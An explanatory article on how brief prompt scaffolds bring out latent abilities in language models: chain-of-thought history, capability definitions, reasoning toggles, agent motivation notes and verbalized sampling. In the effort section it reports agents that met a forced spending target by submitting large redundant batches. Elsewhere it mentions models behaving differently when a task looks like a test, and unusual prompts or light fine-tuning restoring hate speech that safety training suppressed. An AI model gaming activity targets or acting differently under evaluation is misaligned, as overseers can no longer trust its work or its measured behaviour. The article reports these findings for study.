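# Brief instructions that bring out latent abilities in language models: gains, persistence, conflicts and tests

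## What is a prompt scaffold, and when is an ability latent?

How well a large language model does a task depends partly on the wording of the request. A prompt scaffold is a brief, general instruction or opening that a user or developer adds to the request to improve the model's work without giving it the answer. Sometimes a scaffold gets a model to solve problems it otherwise fails, with no change to the model itself. Researchers then call the ability latent, meaning that the model already had it but did not show it.

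A question that shows the effect spread on social media in February 2026: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version twenty times per condition. The model never answered "drive" when given the question alone or with an opening that cast it as an expert advisor. It answered "drive" 17 times out of 20 when Jo added a short instruction to work through four headings: the situation, the task, the action that achieves the task, and the result.

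The instruction contains nothing about cars or distances. Jo's explanation is that the "task" heading makes the model write down the goal before it answers. The goal it wrote was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and about the person in the 3 failures. When Jo replaced the headings with the fact that the car was parked in the driveway at home, the improvement was much smaller, with 6 out of 20 correct. This was a pilot study of one model and one question. With only 20 runs, the exact 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0 to 17% for the bare question and 62 to 97% with the headings, but they are still far apart.

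### How a language model produces an answer

A model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Strawberry" might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. This process is called next-token prediction, and repeating it produces a long answer. The pick is usually partly random, which is why Jo could ask the same question twenty times and get different replies.

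The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. A prompt scaffold can change only the text the model predicts from, not the weights. Each token the model writes is then added to that text.

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may continue a question with more questions. Instruction training teaches it to respond to requests. A reasoning model is further trained to write long reasoning before it answers, without being asked. Chat software also separates the system message, which comes before the conversation and usually holds the developer's instructions, from the user message, which holds what the person typed. Some software also allows a prefill, where the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

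### What a prompt scaffold is not

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "scaffolding" for software built around a model, such as a connection to a calculator. "Agent harness" is a clearer name for this software. A harness can give a model tools and memory it did not have before, whereas a prompt scaffold is only text.

Fine-tuning is further training, so it changes the weights. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count the tuned model as a different model from the original. But they allow that if very little tuning is enough to bring out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

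A worked example in a prompt gives a model more information than a general instruction does. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compares the two on 116 situations that require a model to choose actions in the right order. The line "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" changed success by between −2.8% and +5.2% across six systems. With an added example about a mug that must be heated before it goes on the table, one Qwen-based system went from 41.7% to 58.3%, though another system fell from 89.7% to 85.3%. If the paper had reported only the combined prompt, a reader might have attributed the example's effect to the general instruction.

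Some hints contain part of the answer. The research group Epoch AI tested models on the card game Earthborne Rangers and gave them all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player could think of, which in its words "essentially hands models the answer key". A gain from such advice would be weak evidence of what the models could already do.

Jo's four headings fall on the scaffold side of this line, though not by a wide margin. They contain no facts, but asking what needs to be accomplished points the model to the step it skips in the bare runs. In their favour, they are a standard way of preparing for job interviews and were already in use in Jo's interview-coaching product, so nobody wrote them for the car wash.

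### When a failure hides an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (what someone does on a given occasion). A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in models, where a base model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. Similarly, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may never have had direct access to them, because words are split into tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens this to a perceptual limitation rather than a cognitive one.

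So a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But it is much too generous to say that a model has an ability if at least one prompt makes it succeed reliably. Harding and Sharadin think this is the definition machine-learning practitioners mostly have in mind.

Finding a prompt that works isn't enough to show that an ability is latent, because some prompt can make a model output almost anything. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used automated search to find short strings of tokens that steer a model's next prediction. In tests on Wikipedia passages with three models, strings of ten tokens or fewer could make the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. Strings of four or fewer could sometimes push one of the least likely tokens into first place. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is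 a single fixed transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. If finding a working prompt were enough, that transformer would have every computable ability, even though the prompt supplies the program.

In a simpler example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is correct, but nobody would say it had added the numbers.

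On their own account, a model can do something, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They use scare quotes because they are not claiming that models have intentions. A model counts as "trying" to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. Their behavioural test is whether the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the phrasing does. If 24 replaces 23 in the example above, the model still outputs 57, so it was not "trying" to add. An evaluator discards the replies that fail the test and scores the rest. The model has the ability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the remaining replies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition.

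This handles the 57 case, but I do not think the word "try" is enough on its own, because an evaluator has to decide what the model was trying to do before deciding whether it failed. The car wash case shows the problem. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly seven models with public weights favoured walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference when the trip is to wash the car, but the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount.

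By the behavioural test, these models were hardly "trying" to get the car washed, so their wrong answers would not count. Because this account discards failures so easily, it needs a safeguard. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to set the test in advance, and they warn against claiming an ability when the model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions.

### A definition that a result can contradict

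A usable definition of latent ability can borrow from both sides of this argument. It specifies fixed weights, a type of task, an ordinary prompt, and a scaffold written without seeing the test questions and used unchanged for all of them. It also needs a threshold for reliable success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a tiny probability ε, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher threshold δ, above which the model solves the task dependably.

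Let p₀ be the probability of a correct answer under the ordinary prompt, and pₛ the probability with the scaffold. The ability is latent if p₀ < δ ≤ pₛ on fresh questions and the answers change when the deciding fact changes. The lift is the difference pₛ − p₀, which was 85 percentage points in Jo's experiment.

Fixing the scaffold in advance answers most of the "magic word" objection. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 150 bits, enough to encode the answers to 75 four-option questions. Someone who has the answers could in principle search for a prompt that encodes them, and writing a general instruction beforehand prevents this.

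The requirement that answers track the deciding fact is where the car wash result is weakest. "Drive" is the right answer for a model that registers where the car must be, but also for one that always recommends driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues separate the two by asking a second question in which the requirement is gone, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. Their measure is selectivity:

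S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model picks the cautious option (driving) when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement is absent. A model that always picks driving scores perfectly on the usual question but has a selectivity of 0.

On 100 such pairs, ten models chose the cautious option in 12 to 39% of the cases where it was unnecessary, compared with about 10% for human raters. General instructions barely helped. Asking for step-by-step thinking changed selectivity by −0.013 to +0.009 on the four models tested. Only one of the twelve planned comparisons between prompts and baselines remained significant after statistical correction, with a gain of 0.041.

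Jo's headings were not among those prompts, and Jo did not ask the gift-card version. The goals that Claude wrote down in the successful runs suggest that it succeeded because it considered the car's location. Still, the experiment establishes only a large improvement on one question, and whether it revealed a general ability to notice unstated requirements is open.

### Three reasons for failure

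A model may answer wrongly because it cannot do the task, because it can but does not do so by default, or because its training or instructions stop it, and the score is the same in all three cases.

Inability is the hardest to prove, because someone may later find a prompt that works. The evidence gets stronger the more help evaluators give a model that still fails. In Epoch AI's card game, the full strategy guide helped models achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, still well below the expert human level of 20, so missing advice was evidently not the main problem.

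Failure by default is the kind of failure that scaffolds can fix. *BrainBench* (2026) interprets the car wash mistake as a case where the model knows that cars need to be present but fails to activate that knowledge. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the general idea from inside models. It describes adjusting a model's internal state slightly at the first step of its answer, with no added instruction. This produced step-by-step reasoning and large accuracy gains over direct prompting, even when the prompt discouraged reasoning. The adjustment contained no advice about the problem, so the reasoning must have come from what was already in the weights.

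However, a model can contain information that it cannot use. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal state whether a hidden requirement applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied in the internal state from a prompt that stated the requirement. This moved Qwen's decision towards the right answer by 6.4 nats (a logarithmic unit of relative probability) but barely changed GPT-OSS's (−0.07 nats). A classifier's success is therefore poor evidence of a latent ability until something gets the model to act on the information.

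Safety training is the standard example of training a model not to do something. On Harding and Sharadin's account, training a model to avoid hate speech mostly changes how often it "tries", and leaves its success when it does "try" about the same. They point out that unusual prompts and light fine-tuning can both bring the behaviour back. They admit that their account has difficulty with the extreme case. If training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt, it would sound odd to say that the model still had the ability. One amendment they consider is to require that the attempt be practically available, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of making it.

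Instructions can also block an ability unintentionally. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the four headings to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100. When the same headings were inside the coaching product's full prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo argues that lines such as "Lead with specifics" caused the drop by pushing the model to answer before it reasons. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the headings and correctly identified the need for the car. This fits Jo's explanation well, but the two prompts differed in dozens of ways, and none of the three conditions removed only those lines.

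### Is this science or trial and error?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from varying a model's prompts and measuring its outputs. Many machine-learning researchers look down on this method, but Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that dismissing it is a category error. Developers train models rather than program them, so nobody has a list of what a given model can do. Holtzman and Tan compare a model to a new kind of organism, and prompting to behavioural science. An experimenter changes the input, records the output or its probabilities, and looks for regularities. In their view, a real discovery is behaviour that seemed unlikely beforehand and is predictable afterwards.

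Holtzman and Tan's best argument for prompting is its track record. People first got step-by-step reasoning by asking for it in a prompt, and developers later built it into the training of reasoning models. Prompting also exposes limits. They cite work in which a model could decode a simple letter-shifting cipher but had trouble encoding it, and did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with others. This pattern is evidence of where the ability came from, and finding it didn't require examining the model's internals.

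Critics complain that prompts are brittle and that people try wordings until one scores well, much as a careless scientist tries statistical tests until one comes out significant. On brittleness, Holtzman and Tan reply that the sensitivity is itself data about what influences a model. This is fair, provided experimenters do not assume the words work because of what they mean to a human. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an edit to the training data made "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step".

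Their answer on searching for prompts is less convincing. They say that if a better prompt gives better results, the system running on that prompt has that capability. This may be all that matters to a company deciding what to deploy, but better results don't show that the ability was in the weights, or that the gain will hold on a new set of questions.

An overall gain can hide a loss on the questions an instruction is meant to fix, as happened in the car wash research. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried an instruction to list the conditions necessary for the goal. On their broad 500-question test, the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. The entire gain came from questions where the hidden requirement had been removed. On the questions the instruction was meant to fix, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

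## How much does asking for step-by-step reasoning still help?

The best-known prompt scaffold is the sentence "Let's think step by step". In 2022 it raised one model's score on an arithmetic test from 18% to 79%. On recent models it usually adds a few points or nothing, mainly because developers now train models to reason in steps on their own. The gains have largely disappeared in mathematics, where they used to be biggest, and those that remain are mostly on other tasks.

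### The original results

The technique began with worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight short maths problems, each with a step-by-step solution, before the test question. Researchers call reasoning written out before the final answer a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 540B scored 57% with these examples, compared with 18% when the examples gave only final answers.

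Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect without any examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it finish reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic problems) and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. In one example, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked directly for the number of blue golf balls, the model answered 8. With the added sentence, it worked out that there were 8 golf balls, and then that 4 were blue.

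The exact wording "Let's think step by step" wasn't essential. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith, and the single word "First," did almost as well, scoring 77.3%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, about the same as using no opening.

Not all of the reported gains hold up. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that need some unstated reasoning, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Asking for step-by-step reasoning seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues extracted the answer with a plain "The answer is" in both conditions, the baseline was 54.3%, and asking for reasoning lowered it slightly to 52.3%. The arithmetic gains remained after the same change.

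These are old results on obsolete models, and they are no guide to what the sentence does now.

### Why writing the steps helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, because the text passes through a fixed number of layers whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a long calculation. A model that answers the juggler question immediately has to halve 16 and then halve the result in one pass. If it first writes that there are 8 golf balls, a later pass can use the 8 in the text and only has to halve once. For a model with L layers, writing n tokens before the answer lengthens the longest possible chain of dependent operations from about L to about n × L.

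Wei and colleagues found that, at least in the models they tested, reasoning steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline when models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required, so extra tokens alone didn't explain the gain. Accuracy also stayed close to the baseline when the reasoning came after the answer. If reasoning helped just by bringing up relevant knowledge, its position shouldn't have mattered much.

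The reasoning steps had to be mostly right for the technique to help. Worked examples helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The technique lets a model chain together operations it can already perform, but doesn't supply the operations. On single-step problems the gains were tiny or negative, as one would expect if the benefit comes from chaining.

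### Which tasks gained, and which lost

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compiled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that step-by-step prompting helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. Many people believed at the time that it helped with almost any kind of reasoning. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

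Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. This is a crude way to identify mathematics, since it partly sorts questions by whether the model did a calculation, but it does show where the benefit was.

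Sprague and colleagues then separated making a plan from carrying it out. A model first turned a word problem into a plan, written as a short Python program. It then gave the answer immediately, worked through the program in steps, or handed it to a Python interpreter. Most of the gain came from working through the program rather than from having it, and in most settings the interpreter did best of all. So a chain of thought mainly helped the model keep track of a calculation, which ordinary software does more reliably.

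Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought little gain elsewhere, but it did help some models on two tests designed to need several steps. Scores improved consistently for 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, and improved for 6 on a set of long murder mysteries and similar puzzles.

On some tasks, reasoning in words lowers the score. To find such cases, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, started from psychology experiments in which people do worse when they think aloud. In one task, a model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern and has to judge whether a new string fits. GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when the prompt asked for reasoning, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o got 94.0% by answering directly, though reasoning may not explain the whole gap because those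 are different models.

In another of their experiments, step-by-step reasoning slowed learning. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. Without reasoning, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to label every vehicle correctly. With reasoning it needed 12.5, and it often never labelled them all correctly. Its accuracy stuck at about 8 out of 10, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature alone. The correct labels were already in the conversation, and reasoning no longer hurt performance when the prompt explicitly told the model to match licence plates.

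The parallel with people is only rough. Of the six kinds of task that Liu and colleagues took from psychology, three showed clear losses, including matching photographs of faces, and the other three gave mixed results. In a test of spotting logical contradictions, where explaining makes people worse, GPT-4o's score on one dataset rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with step-by-step reasoning. Still, asking for steps may hurt performance when a task depends on resemblance or on exceptions to a tidy rule.

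### How the instruction moved into training

Models began writing out steps without being asked surprisingly early. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested ChatGPT models on trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. The models often worked through the questions step by step unprompted. They also solved most of them when told to answer as briefly as possible, so their success did not depend entirely on written steps. By 2024, Sprague and colleagues note, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 reasoned in steps by default on reasoning problems.

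*Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* traces reasoning models back to the sentence from Kojima and colleagues. Developers trained these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that can be checked, such as maths and code. This made reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, and the models no longer needed the instruction. The first of them, o1-preview, beat the older GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on a 2024 maths competition and by 22 points on PhD-level science questions. The two models were trained differently, so these gaps don't measure the effect of a prompt. They are far larger than the gain anyone now gets from adding a sentence to one.

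Reasoning also uses many more tokens. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 instead of 55 on a combined index of benchmarks, but used 160 million tokens instead of 7.4 million.

A reasoning model already works step by step, so asking it to do so can at most lengthen its reasoning, which does not always help. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best length got shorter as models became more capable. The effect also depends on the type of question. *BrainBench* found that extended thinking helped with social intent, where the literal reading is often wrong, but hurt on naive physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*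 (2026) links long deliberation with failure on questions about what other people believe, and reports that capping the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem.

### The Wharton test

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured how much a plain instruction to reason step by step still helped. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times per condition to see whether a model was right every time or only on average. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, another added "Think step by step," and a third did not specify how to respond.

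The five non-reasoning models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The step-by-step prompt generally raised their average scores compared with the direct prompt. The largest gains were 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. The step-by-step prompt also made responses take 35 to 600% longer, adding about 5 to 15 seconds.

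Meincke and colleagues also measured consistency by counting the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three models got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dropped by 17.2%.

A prompt can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of questions it gets right on all 25 attempts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, it gets all 25 right with probability p²⁵. Suppose that writing out steps lowers p on an easy question from 0.99 to 0.95. The average for that question falls by only 4 points, but the chance of a perfect 25 falls from about 78% to 28%. Gains on hard questions can easily make up for the 4 points without restoring the lost perfect scores. This hardly matters to someone who wants good answers on average, but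 it could matter more than the gain to someone building a product that has to give the same right answer every time.

The instruction helped the three reasoning models very little. Average scores rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost 13.1% on the measure that required 25 correct answers out of 25. The instruction made responses take 20 to 80% longer, adding 10 to 20 seconds per question.

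Even the gains for the older kind of model are somewhat overstated, because the comparison prompt forbade reasoning. Many of the models reasoned in steps without being asked, and Meincke and colleagues report that the request had little effect on these. The study also covers only one benchmark, and all eight models are now old. But newer tests support the basic finding that asking a model to do what it already does helps little.

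### What the prompt brings back when thinking is off

Many current models let users turn off built-in reasoning to save time and money, and asking for step-by-step reasoning could help when it is off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was run with thinking on, with thinking off (or "minimal", Gemini's lowest setting), and with thinking off plus the words "Think step by step." Another model labeled whether each response contained an actual step of inference before the answer, and its labels matched those of human annotators 98.8% of the time.

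Turning thinking off did not reliably stop models from reasoning. Most models then answered yes/no questions with only the answer 80 to 100% of the time. But on maths problems without answer options, 99.7% of responses still contained visible reasoning, which had moved from the separate thinking section into the ordinary reply.

Adding "Think step by step" mostly restored reasoning where it had disappeared. On StrategyQA, the share of answers without reasoning from the smallest Qwen model fell from 92.3% to 0.4%. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and still answered yes/no and multiple-choice questions mostly without reasoning.

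More visible reasoning did not necessarily mean more correct answers. For the three Qwen models, Lei and colleagues give these accuracies with thinking off, first without the instruction and then with it:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 85.9 → 85.6 | 89.4 → 89.1 | 90.4 → 87.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | 64.9 → 70.3 | 71.3 → 75.7 | 75.4 → 78.9 |
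| MMLU (multiple choice) | 73.4 → 74.8 | 82.7 → 84.1 | 86.4 → 87.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder multiple choice) | 56.7 → 57.5 | 69.1 → 68.6 | 77.9 → 78.6 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 89.9 → 90.1 | 93.4 → 94.2 | 95.3 → 95.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 69.1 → 68.6 | 72.3 → 72.5 | 75.9 → 74.9 |

The sentence once quadrupled a model's score on GSM8K, but it now adds less than a point. Even the smallest of these models gets about 90% without it. The only gains above two points are on StrategyQA, where Kojima and colleagues found no real benefit.

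This result is consistent with what Sprague and colleagues found, although it looks like the reverse. Their comparison prompt told models to answer immediately, which prevented the reasoning that maths problems need. Lei and colleagues only turned off the switch, and the models still reasoned about maths, so the instruction had nothing to add. On StrategyQA, however, the models answered in one word, although the questions need more than one step.

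The StrategyQA gains are too small to be very confident about. With 687 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. All three models improved, which makes the gains more credible, but the models belong to one family and answered the same questions. Turning thinking back on worked better than the instruction, with the largest model scoring 83.3% compared with 78.9%. For the two smaller models, that comparison is less reliable on hard maths because Lei and colleagues cut off the models' thinking at 4,096 tokens. This is probably why those models scored lower on MATH with thinking on than off.

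Lei and colleagues found that the opposite instruction, "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning," had a much bigger effect. Across the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, accuracy on the open-ended maths problems fell by about 15 points on average. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction almost every time and lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 28.5 on MATH. The largest Qwen model almost always reasoned anyway, and its scores barely changed.

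### When the instruction is still worth adding

Asking a reasoning model to reason step by step usually isn't worth it when its thinking is on. Meincke and colleagues found gains of about 3% at best, and the request reliably made responses slower. Neither study included any of the strongest models of late 2026, so those models might benefit slightly on some tasks, but there is no good reason to expect this by default.

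Asking for step-by-step reasoning still helps most when a model without built-in reasoning, or with it turned off, gives a very short answer to a question with several steps. This is likely to happen with yes/no, multiple-choice and classification questions, because models often answer them without any working. If the model already writes out its working, the instruction is probably redundant. If the difficulty is a long calculation and the model can run code, asking for a program is likely to work better.

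Before adding "think step by step", it makes sense to check whether the prompt already contains something like "just give the answer". Removing that line may help far more, as GPT-5.4's losses on maths suggest. If the software needs a short output, the model can often reason first and put the answer in a marked place at the end.

Anyone who adds the instruction should test it on their own questions and ask each question more than once. The Wharton group found that Gemini 1.5 Pro became less consistent, which they could not have seen with a single attempt per question.

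## Which other brief instructions raise performance, and which do not?

Asking a model to work in steps adds little now because most models already do. An instruction can help more when it asks for something a model does not do by default, such as continuing to search after a mediocre result or giving more than one answer. The most striking recent gain of this kind came from telling an agent that its task could be solved. Demands for more effort, offers of money and emotional appeals have mostly done little.

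### Telling an agent that success is possible

The test comes from *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (2026) by Fulcrum, a research group that studies agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps, usually with tools. The agent has to work out what earns a high score from a judge model. It writes guidelines for poems, a second model writes poems that follow them, and the judge scores the poems against a rubric the agent never sees. Each scored poem uses up one "label" from a fixed budget. The agent chooses how many poems to submit at a time, studies the scores and revises its guidelines. When it decides to stop, it submits its final guidelines, which the researchers test on new topics.

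Some judges are harder to please than others, so the researchers put all scores on a common scale:

Ŝ = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

Here S is the average score with the agent's guidelines, S₀ is the score with no guidance, and S₁ is the score when the poem-writing instructions include the rubric itself. A result of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means its guidelines worked as well as the rubric. The result could exceed 1 if better guidelines exist.

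In June 2026 the group published a follow-up on how to improve the agent's performance. Claude Opus 4.6 served as both agent and judge, with five hidden rubrics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. The researchers tried two additions to the agent's prompt. In the "learnability" note, they told the agent that the feedback was enough to learn the task, that some prompt would score around 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score of around 4 was far from the best. In the "strategy" note, they advised it to look for qualitatively different hypotheses, inspect high- and low-scoring poems, run controlled comparisons and check promising discoveries. Neither note described the judge's criteria.

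With a budget of 1,000 labels and GPT-5.5 as the agent, adding only the learnability note raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412. This means the agent closed about 41% of the gap between no guidance and the full rubric, up from about 13%. The strategy advice is harder to judge because most of the later experiments used both notes together.

The agents made these gains without using more feedback. With a budget of 10,000 labels, Opus scored higher with the two notes than without them, and it used fewer labels but wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens. It seems to have thought more about each result. This is a good sign for the prompt, but the size of the effect could be quite different on other work, because all five judges graded poetry and the same model played all of them.

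### Encouragement or information?

Some of the gain from the learnability note may come from the information it gives about the task. The note is true, since the researchers knew that much better scores were possible and told the agent so. An agent whose poems score 4 may be sensible to stop looking if it doesn't know how high scores can go.

The agent learned from the note only that a near-perfect score was possible, not how to reach one. It still had to work out what the judge wanted, so the skill to do so must have been in the weights. The bigger problem is that the result may not generalise far, because someone with a new task often doesn't know whether a near-perfect score is possible and so could not honestly write the note.

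The best control would use the same note on tasks where it is false. Researchers could mix learnable judges with judges that score at random or never go much above 4, and add the note to every task, so that it would not indicate which tasks were worth the effort. If the gains on learnable judges outweighed the labels and tokens wasted on the others, that would be good evidence that agents give up too early by default. If the waste cancelled the gains, the note would mainly be useful to people who already know that a task is learnable. The mix should resemble the work that people actually give to agents, because the result would depend on the proportions.

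An easier check would be to change the number in the note. If the agent stopped at around 5 after reading that 5 was the best possible score, it would be treating the note as a fact about the task. The researchers ran neither control.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, where a brief instruction lowered performance. They added one of ten short prefixes to tasks that ranged from coding to creative writing, and had a model grade the results. In one prefix, they told the model that the task was probably too difficult and that "your effort will make no real difference". This lowered both performance and apparent effort in all five models they tested. The prefix was the same for easy and hard tasks, so it contained no information about their difficulty.

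This shows that even an unverified claim about feasibility can affect results. But the prefix also said there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction to do less, so a model that follows it is not necessarily discouraged. The models were also fairly old and weak, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the strongest.

### Asking for more effort

Agents in the poetry task left much of a large label budget unspent, so the researchers tried to make them continue. In the "work harder" condition, the software saved each final submission and replied with a request to explore further and keep improving. With a budget of 10,000 labels, agents in 13 of 15 runs responded by explicitly saying that they had run out of useful ideas. They then kept replying to the messages but stopped buying labels, with more than half of the budget left on average.

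A stricter version, which told the agents that the final evaluation would unlock only after they had spent 95% of their labels, made things worse in a different way. The agents spent the labels, but often by submitting huge batches of poems from guidelines they had already tested, which taught them little. An instruction that sets a target for activity can therefore increase the activity without producing its intended benefit.

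Starting again with a fresh agent worked much better. When one agent submitted its answer, the software replaced it with a new one, which received a summary and all the earlier results. Together with the two notes, these handoffs roughly doubled the score at every budget, but they change the agent harness rather than the prompt. The researchers also tried a long addition to the system prompt that told the agent to really try and explained what this meant, without referring to the task. It did not help, though they caution that a better version might. The learnability note did help, perhaps because it gave the agent a specific fact rather than general encouragement.

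Instructions about what kind of effort to make may help slightly more. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025) compares framings of the same tasks on only one model, the open GPT-OSS-20B. Wording that made a task look like a test added hundreds of characters of reasoning, sometimes over a thousand, with limited or inconsistent gains in accuracy. Praising caution reduced confident errors, and modestly improved accuracy when the model was set to reason at length. Praising competence made answers shorter and riskier.

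### Asking for several answers

Some instructions are meant to increase variety. A chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that responses vary more when the prompt is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The model then lists five jokes with a probability for each.

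Their explanation starts with how developers train chat models on human ratings. People tend to prefer familiar text, so the ratings reward typical answers as well as good ones. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness and found that raters still favoured the response that a base model considered more likely. They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

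r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model.

A small preference can have a large effect after training. Training also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. Among answers of equal quality, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

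π_ref(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

If γ is 5, a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁵, or 32, times as likely. The model can still produce the less typical joke, but users rarely see it. When a prompt asks for a set of answers with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an automatic measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with an ordinary request. People noticed the difference too. *Verbalized Sampling* reports these average human ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

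| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
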